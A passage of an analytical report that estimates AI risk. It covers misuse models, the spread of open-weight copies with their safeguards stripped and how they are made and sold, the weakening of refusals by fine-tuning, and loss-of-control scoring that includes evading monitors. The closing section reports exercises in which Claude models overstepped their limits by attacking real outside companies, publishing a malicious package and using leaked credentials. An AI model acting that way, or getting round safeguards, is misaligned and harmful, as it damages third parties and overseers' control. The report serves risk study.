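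A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of attack. They range in sophistication from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. The others are data theft with purchased passwords, selling access to hacked networks, knocking a service offline with floods of traffic, ransomware attacks on small and on large companies, and sabotage of small and of large infrastructure sites.

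In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. The researchers estimated the largest rise for amateur phishing, reasoning that AI already helps to write personalised emails and collect information about targets. Their estimates fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. They attribute the falls partly to their judgment that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to using narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI, so the falls are not a reason to ignore these attacks.

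Those estimates came from another AI model. Nine human experts had assessed only the scenario of ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 percent lower. When these differences are carried through to total losses, the human and model estimates of the rise could differ by more than a factor of ten.

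Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact numbers for decisions or reading the results as a forecast. The figures are more useful for showing where the disagreements are. The figures also describe the AI of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

The cyber study also gives less support to counting refusals than its approach might suggest, because it assumes that every attacker has full access to the model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using an altered open-weight model. This sets the part of the formula above in square brackets at 1. Murray and colleagues acknowledge leaving out a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access, explaining that even leading models remained easy to manipulate. Anyone who wants to credit refusals can multiply the result by that factor, which would be 0.28 in the worked example.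 People who disagree about counting refusals can therefore use the same risk model with different values for this factor.

### Treating refusals as a delay

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do include safeguards. They consider a hosted assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and they treat refusals, filters and account bans as obstacles that cost time. With τ for the time that a person spends on an attempt, their estimate of yearly harm is

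R = a·D·∫ p(τ) f(τ) dτ.

Here a is the number of attempts in a year, D is the damage from a success, and p(τ) is the chance of succeeding after spending time τ. The function f(τ) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and the integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. The developer finds the harm the assistant adds by subtracting the same estimate for a world without it.

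Safeguards change p(τ), the chance of success after working for time τ. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted assistant would have a 10 percent chance of success after 30 days, and getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days. The novice now needs 90 days to reach the same 10 percent, and anyone who gives up after a month never reaches it. To estimate the delay, the developer pays skilled testers to break the safeguards and records how long they take. Measuring the delay is more realistic than using a fixed refusal rate, since a determined person who meets a refusal will usually try again.

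Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if someone discovers a method that defeats all the safeguards at once. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable limit, so a developer who could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so the three-month figure is only illustrative.

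The calculation depends on the developer's ability to respond, and the example safety case assumes that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Neither condition holds for an open-weight model. A published copy with the safeguards removed works like a permanent universal jailbreak, and the developer can't restrict access to it. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their analysis. Their approach is good evidence that estimates of expected harm can include refusals for hosted models, but it can't provide a value for t for open-weight ones.

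### The missing estimate for a model's own conduct

All of these estimates concern misuse. Murray and colleagues believe their six-step method would also work for loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Historical records are less helpful for loss of control, because there is no pre-AI rate to use as a baseline.

The closest published parallel to the own-conduct half of the formula is a score from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They multiply three measurements: how far a model pursues aims its users don't intend, how capable it is of causing harm, and how well it evades monitoring. A very capable model therefore gets a low score if it has almost no tendency to pursue such aims. Across 13 leading models, the score correlated at 0.84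 with how often the models failed in simulated scenarios, meaning they completed a harmful task without the monitor noticing. Capability alone did not explain the differences. For example, GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although their capabilities were similar.

This supports measuring dispositions as well as capabilities, but the score can't be used as c. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the results indicate which models are more prone to failure under those conditions, not how often an ordinary deployment would cause harm.

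## How much AI use runs on unaltered models

The first of the four replies, that most copies run unaltered, depends on m, the altered share of deployments. No public statistic measures m directly, so an estimate has to combine the share of AI use that goes to open-weight models with the share of that use that runs on altered versions. Both shares are hard to measure. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) describes all the available measurements of open-model adoption, which Lambert tracks on a public dashboard, as very imprecise.

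### The open-weight share

Most usage figures count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some of the best come from gateways, services that pass developers' requests to the models they choose. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers traffic on that company's gateway in July 2026, and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) gives the August figure. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports the split on another gateway, OpenRouter, among models that the data identify by name. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) summarises an index from Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses.

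| What the figure counts | Month in 2026 | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | June | 69.1% |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway | July | 36% |
| Spending on Vercel's gateway | July | 8.6% |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway | August | 56% |
| Business tokens in the Databricks index | July | 7.3% |
| Business tokens in the Databricks index | November | 30.9% |

These figures disagree partly because they cover different customers. Gateways attract developers who compare prices and switch models often, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Gateway figures also leave out people who type directly into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Including those people would lower the open-weight share, while including those companies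 would raise it.

Counting users gives a different result. In the developer survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79 percent of respondents used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private, and half used both. The survey counts someone who tries an open model once a month the same as someone who runs a business on it.

Heavy use of open-weight models doesn't by itself mean that much of that use runs on altered models. Vercel's open-weight figures for July cover four companies that serve their own models at scale: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI. A developer who uses DeepSeek's own service gets the version DeepSeek chose to run, just as a Claude user gets Anthropic's. The recent shift towards open-weight models could therefore have happened with hardly any change in the use of modified models.

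Tokens may also be a poor guide to where unintended harm would occur. Anthropic's models handled 30 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July but accounted for 65 percent of the spending and more than 80 percent of spending on coding agents. An agent that can change files and run commands has more opportunities to do damage than a cheap model that labels customer complaints. If expensive use is also riskier, closed models account for more of the risk than their share of tokens suggests. This may not last, because more than 90 percent of July's growth in the open-weight share of spending went to Moonshot and Z.AI, whose newest models at the time were built for long-running agent work.

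### Compression, fine-tuning and stripping

People who hold a model's weights change them for different reasons. Many only want the model to fit on a smaller computer, so they compress it, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. They try to keep its behaviour as close to the original as possible. Others fine-tune it to change its behaviour, but only on an ordinary task such as sorting invoices. People who make stripped copies want to remove the model's refusals. A compressed copy is not strictly unaltered, and compression might shift its behaviour slightly, but for estimating m it makes sense to group it with the original, since nobody has trained it to behave differently.

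The best evidence on how common these changes are comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). They looked more closely at each week's 200 most downloaded models, 2,875 in all, which accounted for about half of the downloads. In this sample, 21 percent of downloads went to models made by fine-tuning another model, 16 percent to models with further pre-training, and 4 percent to compressed versions.

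The first two add up to 37 percent, which is too large to dismiss but isn't a sound estimate of m for chatbots and agents. Only 22 percent of the sampled downloads were of models that generate text. Many of the others produce images or convert text into a form that search engines can use. The definition of a derived model is also broad, covering any model that starts from another model's weights, whoever did the extra training. A company's official chatbot therefore counts as derived if the company trained it from its own base model, even though people who run that chatbot are using exactly what the company released. On the other hand, the sample leaves out hundreds of thousands of less popular models, where small fine-tuning projects are probably more common.

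Quantised (compressed) models rose from 3.8 percent of downloads in the sample in 2024 to 12.2 percent in 2025. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models to run more efficiently received over 22 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Counting every modified file as an altered model would therefore be increasingly misleading.

Counting models instead of downloads has the same problem. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the site. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, of which 13 were only compressed. Two of the five fine-tuned versions had descendants of their own, bringing the family to 146 derivatives. In that total, a model with three users counts as much as one with three million. Both studies also classify derivatives by method rather than purpose,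 so an invoice sorter and a stripped copy can fall into the same category.

### Why downloads are not use

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. They still call downloads a proxy for use at best. Some software downloads models automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small, old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

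*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading open language models, describes how download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once, copy it to thousands of machines and serve millions of customers, and the site records one download. Cloud companies may keep their own copies too. Downloads therefore tend to overstate the use of small models that people and programs fetch repeatedly, and to understate large commercial deployments.

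Different companies lead in downloads and in usage. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than twice as many downloads as those of the next eight major developers combined. But on OpenRouter a month earlier, DeepSeek led with 31 percent of the tokens that went to open models. Lambert and Brand find that download and usage data show the same broad trends, such as the rise of Chinese models, but that agreement is not enough to infer a share of deployments from a share of downloads. Their count of derivatives also excludes copies repackaged for home computers, so it is not directly comparable with counts that include them.

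### Customised models in business

The strongest evidence against a small m comes from Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for other businesses. According to *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*, it handled more than 40 trillion tokens a day in July 2026, and over 95 percent came from models specialised on customers' own data. That is at least ten times the traffic of Vercel's gateway, which handles tens of trillions of tokens a month. Businesses have little reason to publish models trained on private data, so most such models probably never appear on Hugging Face.

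The announcement was for investors, and Fireworks makes its money from customisation. It doesn't specify how much training makes a model "specialized". It is also hard to reconcile with a later statement. Lambert reports that in November the company said its customised models alone handled more than 40 trillion tokens a day, and that this part of the business had more than doubled since the summer. But if 95 percent of July's 40 trillion tokens a day came from such models, that was 38 trillion, and more than doubling it would give over 76 trillion.

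Even if the true volume were half what is claimed, a great deal of commercial AI would still run on altered weights. But the risk from this use is not necessarily proportional to its volume. A model that a company has trained to extract dates from contracts may process billions of tokens without access to anything it could damage.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

The main objection to the first reply is that many of these altered models may have lost some of their safety training without anyone noticing. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. Screening training data for toxic content doesn't help when the examples contain none. *DataShield* (2026) proposes a filter for harmless examples likely to have this effect, so a company can remove them before training.

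It is less clear how much safety a typical business would lose by fine-tuning a model. Some of the experiments behind the 100-example warning deliberately looked for the harmless examples that would most damage a model's safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, criticise earlier work for choosing its training settings almost arbitrarily. They wanted to know what happens when someone fine-tunes a model to do a job well, as a practitioner would.

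The researchers fine-tuned four small models, two Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights and two Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion. They trained each on five harmless datasets with four combinations of settings, going through the data five times in each run. The training method, LoRA, leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional ones. The researchers then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from four sources, and another AI model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each response was harmful.

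One dataset contained general instructions and had no simple measure of success. For the other four, the researchers could check the answers, so they picked the most accurate version of each model. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses from that version.

| Model | Before | School maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple choice | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
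| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The most alarming numbers are misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, although they contained no harmful information. The true-or-false task caused similar problems.

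The maths and science tasks, which required written explanations, are a better guide. Four of their eight results got worse, all by less than 2 percentage points, and the other four improved. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell, which the researchers could not explain. A company that stops training early to save money might therefore end up with a less safe model than one that continues.

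The results also depended on the test. After maths training, the larger Llama looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. For the smallest model, the share of harmful responses sometimes fell while the share of requests it complied with rose. A reported change of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more dangerous.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tried SafeLoRA, a technique that restricts fine-tuning to changes that interfere less with the original safety training. For the larger Llama on maths, one setting cut harmful responses from 6.9 to 3.2 percent and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. A stricter setting cut harmful responses to 2.5 percent but lowered accuracy from 68 to 50 percent. For the larger Qwen model on science, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave harmful responses 9.7 percent of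 the time, compared with 5.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, so a company can't assume the technique has worked.

This is reasonable evidence that careful fine-tuning for a narrow job often leaves most refusals in place. It doesn't refute the experiments that found severe losses, because it covers only small models, one fine-tuning method and requests in English. It also covers only responses to harmful requests, not whether an agent deletes files it should leave alone.

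### What a derivative inherits

The maths and science results suggest that the model a company starts from still matters after fine-tuning. The larger Llama was the safest of the four models both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on either task, and the larger Qwen was second each time. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the two safest were also the two largest. But the results fit the idea that a developer's work on dispositions carries over, at least partly, to versions that other people make.

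The smaller Qwen model started with by far the highest rate of harmful responses, and fine-tuning it on maths or science lowered that rate. An assessor therefore can't estimate every derivative's score by subtracting a fixed penalty from the original's.

Harm from models' own conduct also depends on how much more often altered copies act harmfully. If a share m of copies are altered, and each is k times as likely as the original to do something harmful, total harm from conduct is 1 − m + mk times what it would be if every copy ran unaltered. The larger Llama's rate of harmful responses rose by a factor of about 1.4 after maths training. If m were 10 percent and conduct worsened by the same factor, total harm would rise by 4 percent. With the same m, if fine-tuning made harmful acts ten times as likely, total harm would nearly double. There is no good measurement of k, and it could matter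 more than m.

Users of a derivative often can't find out what has happened to its safety training. Laufer and colleagues found that on Hugging Face, the document describing an original model is on average about twice as long as the one describing its derivative, and that about 30 percent of derivatives have descriptions that mention automatic generation. A company that customises a model has good reason to check whether it does the job, but may not think to check whether it still refuses requests unrelated to that job.

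### A range for the altered share

We can estimate m roughly by multiplying the open-weight share of tokens by the share of open-weight use that runs on fine-tuned models. This estimate leaves out customised closed models, which are probably a small part of the total now that OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It also counts compressed copies as unaltered.

| Estimate | Open-weight share of tokens | Share of those on fine-tuned weights | m |
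|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Middle | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| High | 56% | 70% | 39% |

The low estimate takes its first figure from a November 2025 study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, cited by Longpre and colleagues, in which closed models had 80 percent of usage. It assumes that most people use open models as their developers serve them. The middle estimate uses Mozilla's July 2026 figure, roughly a third of usage for open models, and sets the fine-tuned share a little below the 37 percent from the download data. The high estimate applies Vercel's August figure to all AI use and assumes that many providers resemble Fireworks. The second column of percentages is largely judgment, so a range of 2 to 40 percent is more defensible than any single number.

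Even at the top of the range, most AI use probably runs on unaltered weights. The reply is strongest for closed models and much weaker for a particular open-weight model that businesses like to customise, because more than half of that model's use could be on altered weights. Tokens are also only a stand-in for deployments. m would probably be lower if it were based on people instead, because so many people use the big companies' own chatbots.

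Companies that run open-weight models for others could narrow the range by publishing how many tokens they process with original, compressed and fine-tuned versions, with a clear definition of each. Lambert has not seen Amazon or Microsoft break down usage by type of model, and their cloud services probably carry much of this traffic. To estimate k, researchers would need to take a random sample of the customised models that businesses use and test each against its original, both on harmful requests and on ordinary jobs where the model has enough access to do damage.

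## Who removes safeguards, and how far altered copies spread

Even if most AI use involves unaltered weights, the people who intend harm may be the ones running copies with the safeguards removed. A common reply is that few people have both the will to do serious harm and the skill to remove a model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues agree that many users of open-weight models will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but they remain concerned about highly motivated malicious actors.

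In the formula for expected harm, B is the number of users who intend harm and t is the share of them who have a copy of the model without safeguards. Lack of skill limits t only if these users have to remove the safeguards themselves, and usually they don't.

### Types of actor

Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of people and groups who might misuse an open-weight model:

| Type | What they can do |
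|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models with existing software and use published tricks to get around refusals, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on a single server with public tools |
| Professional teams | Retrain all of a model's weights and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's own team in expertise, private data, money and computing power |

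*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers in more detail, using six attributes with four or five tiers each. It illustrates the attributes with two imaginary attackers, a radicalised microbiology researcher working alone and a five-person criminal group that wants quick money.

| Attribute | Lone researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
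| Technical sophistication with AI | Runs models independently | Builds software around models |
| Prior knowledge of the field | Some specific expertise | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | Works alone | A few people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | Access to a university laboratory | Its own dedicated equipment |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
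| Time | One to six months | One day to a week |

Zhang places the ability to change a model's weights in the fourth of five tiers of technical sophistication. Neither of these attackers reaches that tier, so a count of people able to remove a model's safeguards would exclude them both. But both could run a copy that someone else had published with the safeguards already removed.

Money and time are weak barriers too. Zhang cites an analysis of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Removing a model's refusals cost about $50 to $1,200 in the cases described earlier. About one in five plots in American terrorism data took ten days or less to plan. Most people would need longer than that to learn how to edit a neural network, but they can download a copy that someone else has already altered in an afternoon.

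These attributes describe attackers' capabilities, but not their number or motives. Developers' safety policies don't supply this information either. Zhang looked for descriptions of attackers in the policies of 12 developers. One of the most specific, from the company Magic, describes a hypothetical talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no particular attacker. A claim that few people could misuse a model is hard to check if the developer hasn't specified what those people would need.

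### One modifier, many users

Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between their four types matters more than any one type. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. The size of t therefore depends on how many ill-intentioned people can get an altered copy, and hardly at all on how many can make one.

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose descriptions suggested that someone had stripped their safeguards. An AI model sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30 percent as false matches. The rest included 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. The others were mostly blends of several models, along with some datasets.

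At least 1,055 accounts had published an original stripped model, and 61 percent of those had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts, most of which had not stripped a model themselves, compressed other people's stripped models so that they would run on ordinary computers. Each original led to 2.4 compressed copies on average, but popular ones spread much further. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each.

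Making an original stripped model has also become easier. In late 2025, a free program reduced the job to a single command. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The program produced 54 percent of the new originals in early 2026, but it doesn't explain the whole increase, because the other 46 percent would still amount to about 155 a month, well above the earlier 89.

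*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the American public radio station WYSU, describes the same change. In it, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that stripping a model used to take a senior data scientist but now takes only a $400 laptop. Zhang's fourth tier is therefore probably too high for this method. The skill needed to remove refusals is less scarce than the reply assumes, even without counting people who only download the altered model.

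People also strip safeguards from whichever open-weight models are popular. 10a Labs found that the Chinese share of new stripped models and copies rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent by the second quarter of 2025, mainly because Alibaba's Qwen family had become so widely used. It found no sign of a particular preference for Chinese models.

### How many copies there are, and whether they comply

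Two earlier studies counted models stripped of safeguards. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" and found 8,608 entries by September 2025. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from a small set of known examples, traced the models and data that people had used to build other models, and identified 11,598 models as uncensored.

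These totals are larger than the number of distinct models that someone has stripped of safeguards. About three quarters of the models in Lin and colleagues' count were compressed versions of others. Their definition also covers models that never had safeguards, including the most downloaded model on their list, a base model with almost 20 million downloads that its developer released without training it to refuse. Sokhansanj's search terms probably also caught some role-play models whose makers had no particular interest in removing refusals. The 3,471 originals in 10a Labs' study are closer to what people usually mean by a stripped model, although an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked it by hand.

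Sokhansanj tested compliance by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The requests involved topics such as fraud, disinformation and evading regulations, and nearly all were asked without tricks. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39 percent, which raised that group's average. Another AI model judged the answers, and its judgments about compliance matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7 percent of a sample of 300.

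Lin and colleagues found a similar difference with other models and requests. The uncensored models they tested answered 69 percent of harmful requests without a refusal, compared with 23 percent for ordinary models. A copy with safeguards removed still refuses fairly often, and someone who downloads one at random may have to try another. But people can use reviews to choose a model, and the most compliant one in Sokhansanj's test fully answered nearly every request.

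Neither test measured whether the answers would help anyone do harm. In Sokhansanj's results, compliance had no clear relation to model size, so a small model without safeguards can comply as often as a large one. But it will usually contain less knowledge, as FAR.AI's safety-gap measurements showed.

Downloads give a rough idea of how many people use models with their safeguards removed. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of these models, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single mainstream Qwen model. This fits the view that they make up a small part of all AI use. But the total is large compared with the thousand or so accounts that make them. If only one download in a hundred represented a different person, about 430,000 people would have had a copy.

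### What people build with them

The software people build on stripped models offers some evidence of their intentions. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended such a model. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16 percent.

The AI model used to sort the projects labelled 411 (25 percent) explicitly malicious. This label covered projects designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and projects for content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The model labelled the other 75 percent ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. 10a Labs points out that even the makers of ambiguous projects deliberately chose a model without safeguards. That choice is weak evidence of bad intent, because someone may want a chatbot that discusses sex or answers a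 harmless question about poisons.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower share in a smaller, earlier set of projects on the same site. Two security professionals reviewed the projects by hand and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged most of these benign and only 14 (6 percent) malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. The share may have risen from 6 to 25 percent over time, but the difference could also come from different definitions and from the other study's use of an AI model instead of human reviewers. Both studies counted projects, not people, so neither percentage is an estimate of how many users intend harm.

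Commercial services reach people who would never install such software. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One of the role-play services had more than 14,000 active users and reportedly offered scenarios involving child sexual abuse, which it later began to remove.

The same researchers looked for uncensored models on three underground forums where criminals trade tools and advice. Only 32 of 16,106 listings, or 0.2 percent, referred to one. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one. These figures may understate criminals' interest in stripped models, because the researchers searched for models by name and sellers have a reason to hide which model they use. One website in the study had renamed its models, and the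 researchers identified them only from users' discussions.

More recent reports show that criminals can buy uncensored AI ready-made. In *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, Markovic (2026) describes a subscription service that the security company Sophos found for sale on a hacking forum. The service can generate malware, and subscribers need neither skill in machine learning nor a powerful computer. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that another service marketed to cybercriminals was reselling access to Grok, the hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with its refusals bypassed, so its customers weren't using altered weights.

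In the formula, customers of a service that runs a stripped model count toward t. A reseller that gets around a hosted model's refusals instead lowers r, the share of harmful attempts those refusals stop, until the provider closes the reseller's accounts.

### Whether taking copies down helps

Bengio and colleagues note that removing models from the main download sites mostly stops casual users, but removal would probably have the most effect if it targeted the few accounts that do much of the distribution. In 10a Labs' data, three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that models uploaded by five accounts made up 60.6 percent of the downloads.

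Removing the originals would leave the compressed copies up, because those are in other people's accounts. One of the three largest distributors has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed copies, but 10a Labs reports that the models still circulate in other copies. Lin and colleagues found that 33 percent of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms.

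The sites have not tried very hard, either. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Hugging Face had taken down one that its maker advertised for cyberattacks, but many others remained. A stricter policy would probably reduce t among people who give up after the first site they try. It would do little about those who keep looking, who are probably more dangerous.

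### The cost of running the largest models

The reply about skill is more persuasive for the most capable open-weight models. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

The stripped models in circulation are mostly small. Sokhansanj found that the most common size was about 8 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, such a model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a mid-range graphics card for a home computer can provide. A model with a trillion weights would need 500 gigabytes, even after compression to half a byte per weight. An Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, costs roughly $40,000, according to Zhang. Holding the larger model would take seven of these chips, which would cost about $280,000 before the rest of the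 machine, far more than nearly all of the 40 terrorist plots cost.

Few people can own the hardware to run the strongest models with safeguards removed, but anyone can rent chips by the hour or pay a company that runs the model for many customers. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter and concluded that hosted versions were rare. 10a Labs later described a company that had commissioned its own uncensored model and was selling access for $0.20 per million input tokens. This example shows that legitimate businesses see a market for uncensored AI, but the model had 24 billion weights, so it isn't evidence that anyone offers the largest models this way.

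An assessor should therefore use a different t for each model. For a popular model that fits on a home computer, it is prudent to assume that anyone with bad intentions who wants a stripped copy can get one. For a model that needs a rack of specialised chips, t may be much lower, at least until somebody sells cheap access. The hardware requirement gives some protection where it matters most, since the largest models have the most dangerous knowledge, but it would do so even if the developer had never trained the model to refuse.

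### Harmless users and scarce intent

Many people who use models with their safeguards removed mean no harm. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals as legitimate uses, and a researcher quoted in the same WYSU report says police may use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of a popular program for removing refusals objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable for everyone else. These are good reasons not to treat every download as a threat, and they would matter in deciding whether to restrict such models.

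But they don't reduce t. In the worked example, 200 of the 1,000 people who intend harm have a stripped copy. If a million people use stripped copies altogether, 99.98 percent of them intend no harm, but t is still 20 percent, because it measures the share of people intending harm who have a stripped copy.

Harmless users may even help keep t high. The largest distributor in 10a Labs' study takes public requests for models to compress, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Anyone can download the results, so a hobbyist who requests a compressed model for writing horror stories also makes it available to someone planning a fraud.

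The claim that few people intend serious harm is hard to test directly because people can run these models offline, where no developer can see what they ask. The WYSU report collects a few cases. A person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a program for removing them. These cases show that some people intend serious harm, but not how many.

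B surely depends on the crime. Very few people want to kill thousands of strangers, but many criminals make a business of online fraud, so B can be small for a biological attack and large for phishing. Fraud is also easier to help with. In Sokhansanj's tests, unmodified models complied with almost no requests for harmful instructions, which included fraud and manipulation, while modified models complied with more than 75 percent. Some of the modified models were small enough to run on a home computer.

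When fewer people want to misuse a model, the expected harm from misuse falls, and more of the remaining risk comes from the model's own conduct. Refusals don't become more valuable. Suppose everyone who intends harm has a copy with its safeguards removed, so refusals prevent no harm. If the number of such people, B, falls from 1,000 to 10, expected harm from misuse falls from $100 million to $1 million, but unaltered models still do $9.5 million of harm by their own conduct.

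## Whether unaltered models cause harm by their own conduct

A model can cause harm by its own conduct without anyone tampering with it, and the people running the model usually want to keep the dispositions that prevent such harm. The initial quality of those dispositions therefore matters most. Much of the evidence on that quality comes from invented scenarios, but Anthropic and OpenAI also reported real incidents in 2026.

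### One tendency in many copies

When a company runs a thousand copies of a model, they all have the same weights, so a situation that brings out a bad tendency in one copy will probably do so in others that meet the same situation. A thousand human administrators would have different temperaments, and one reckless person among them could do only so much damage.

In one incident described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the same exercise, which involved breaking into a fictional company's chat application. All four came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked it. Running four copies gave no protection because they all had the same disposition.

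Copies of a model don't always act alike, because a model chooses its words partly at random and a small difference early in a task can change what it does later. The copies share something closer to a probability of acting badly than a fixed action. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

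Sharing a flaw doesn't change the average number of harmful acts, but it changes how they bunch together. If N copies each have a probability p of a harmful act, and the outcomes of any two copies have a correlation ρ, then

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

In the earlier example, 9.5 million unaltered deployments produce an average of 95 harmful acts a year if each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of committing one. If the copies fail independently, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 10, so most years have between 75 and 115 harmful acts. If ρ is only 0.0001, the standard deviation rises to about 300. Most years would then have fewer than 95 harmful acts, but an occasional year would have many hundreds. Banks and hospitals that can cope with scattered failures may not cope with that many at once.

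Tse and colleagues warn of such correlated failures when a few open models underlie many applications.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise required a model to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. As is standard in such evaluations, the models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

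| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated outsider's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
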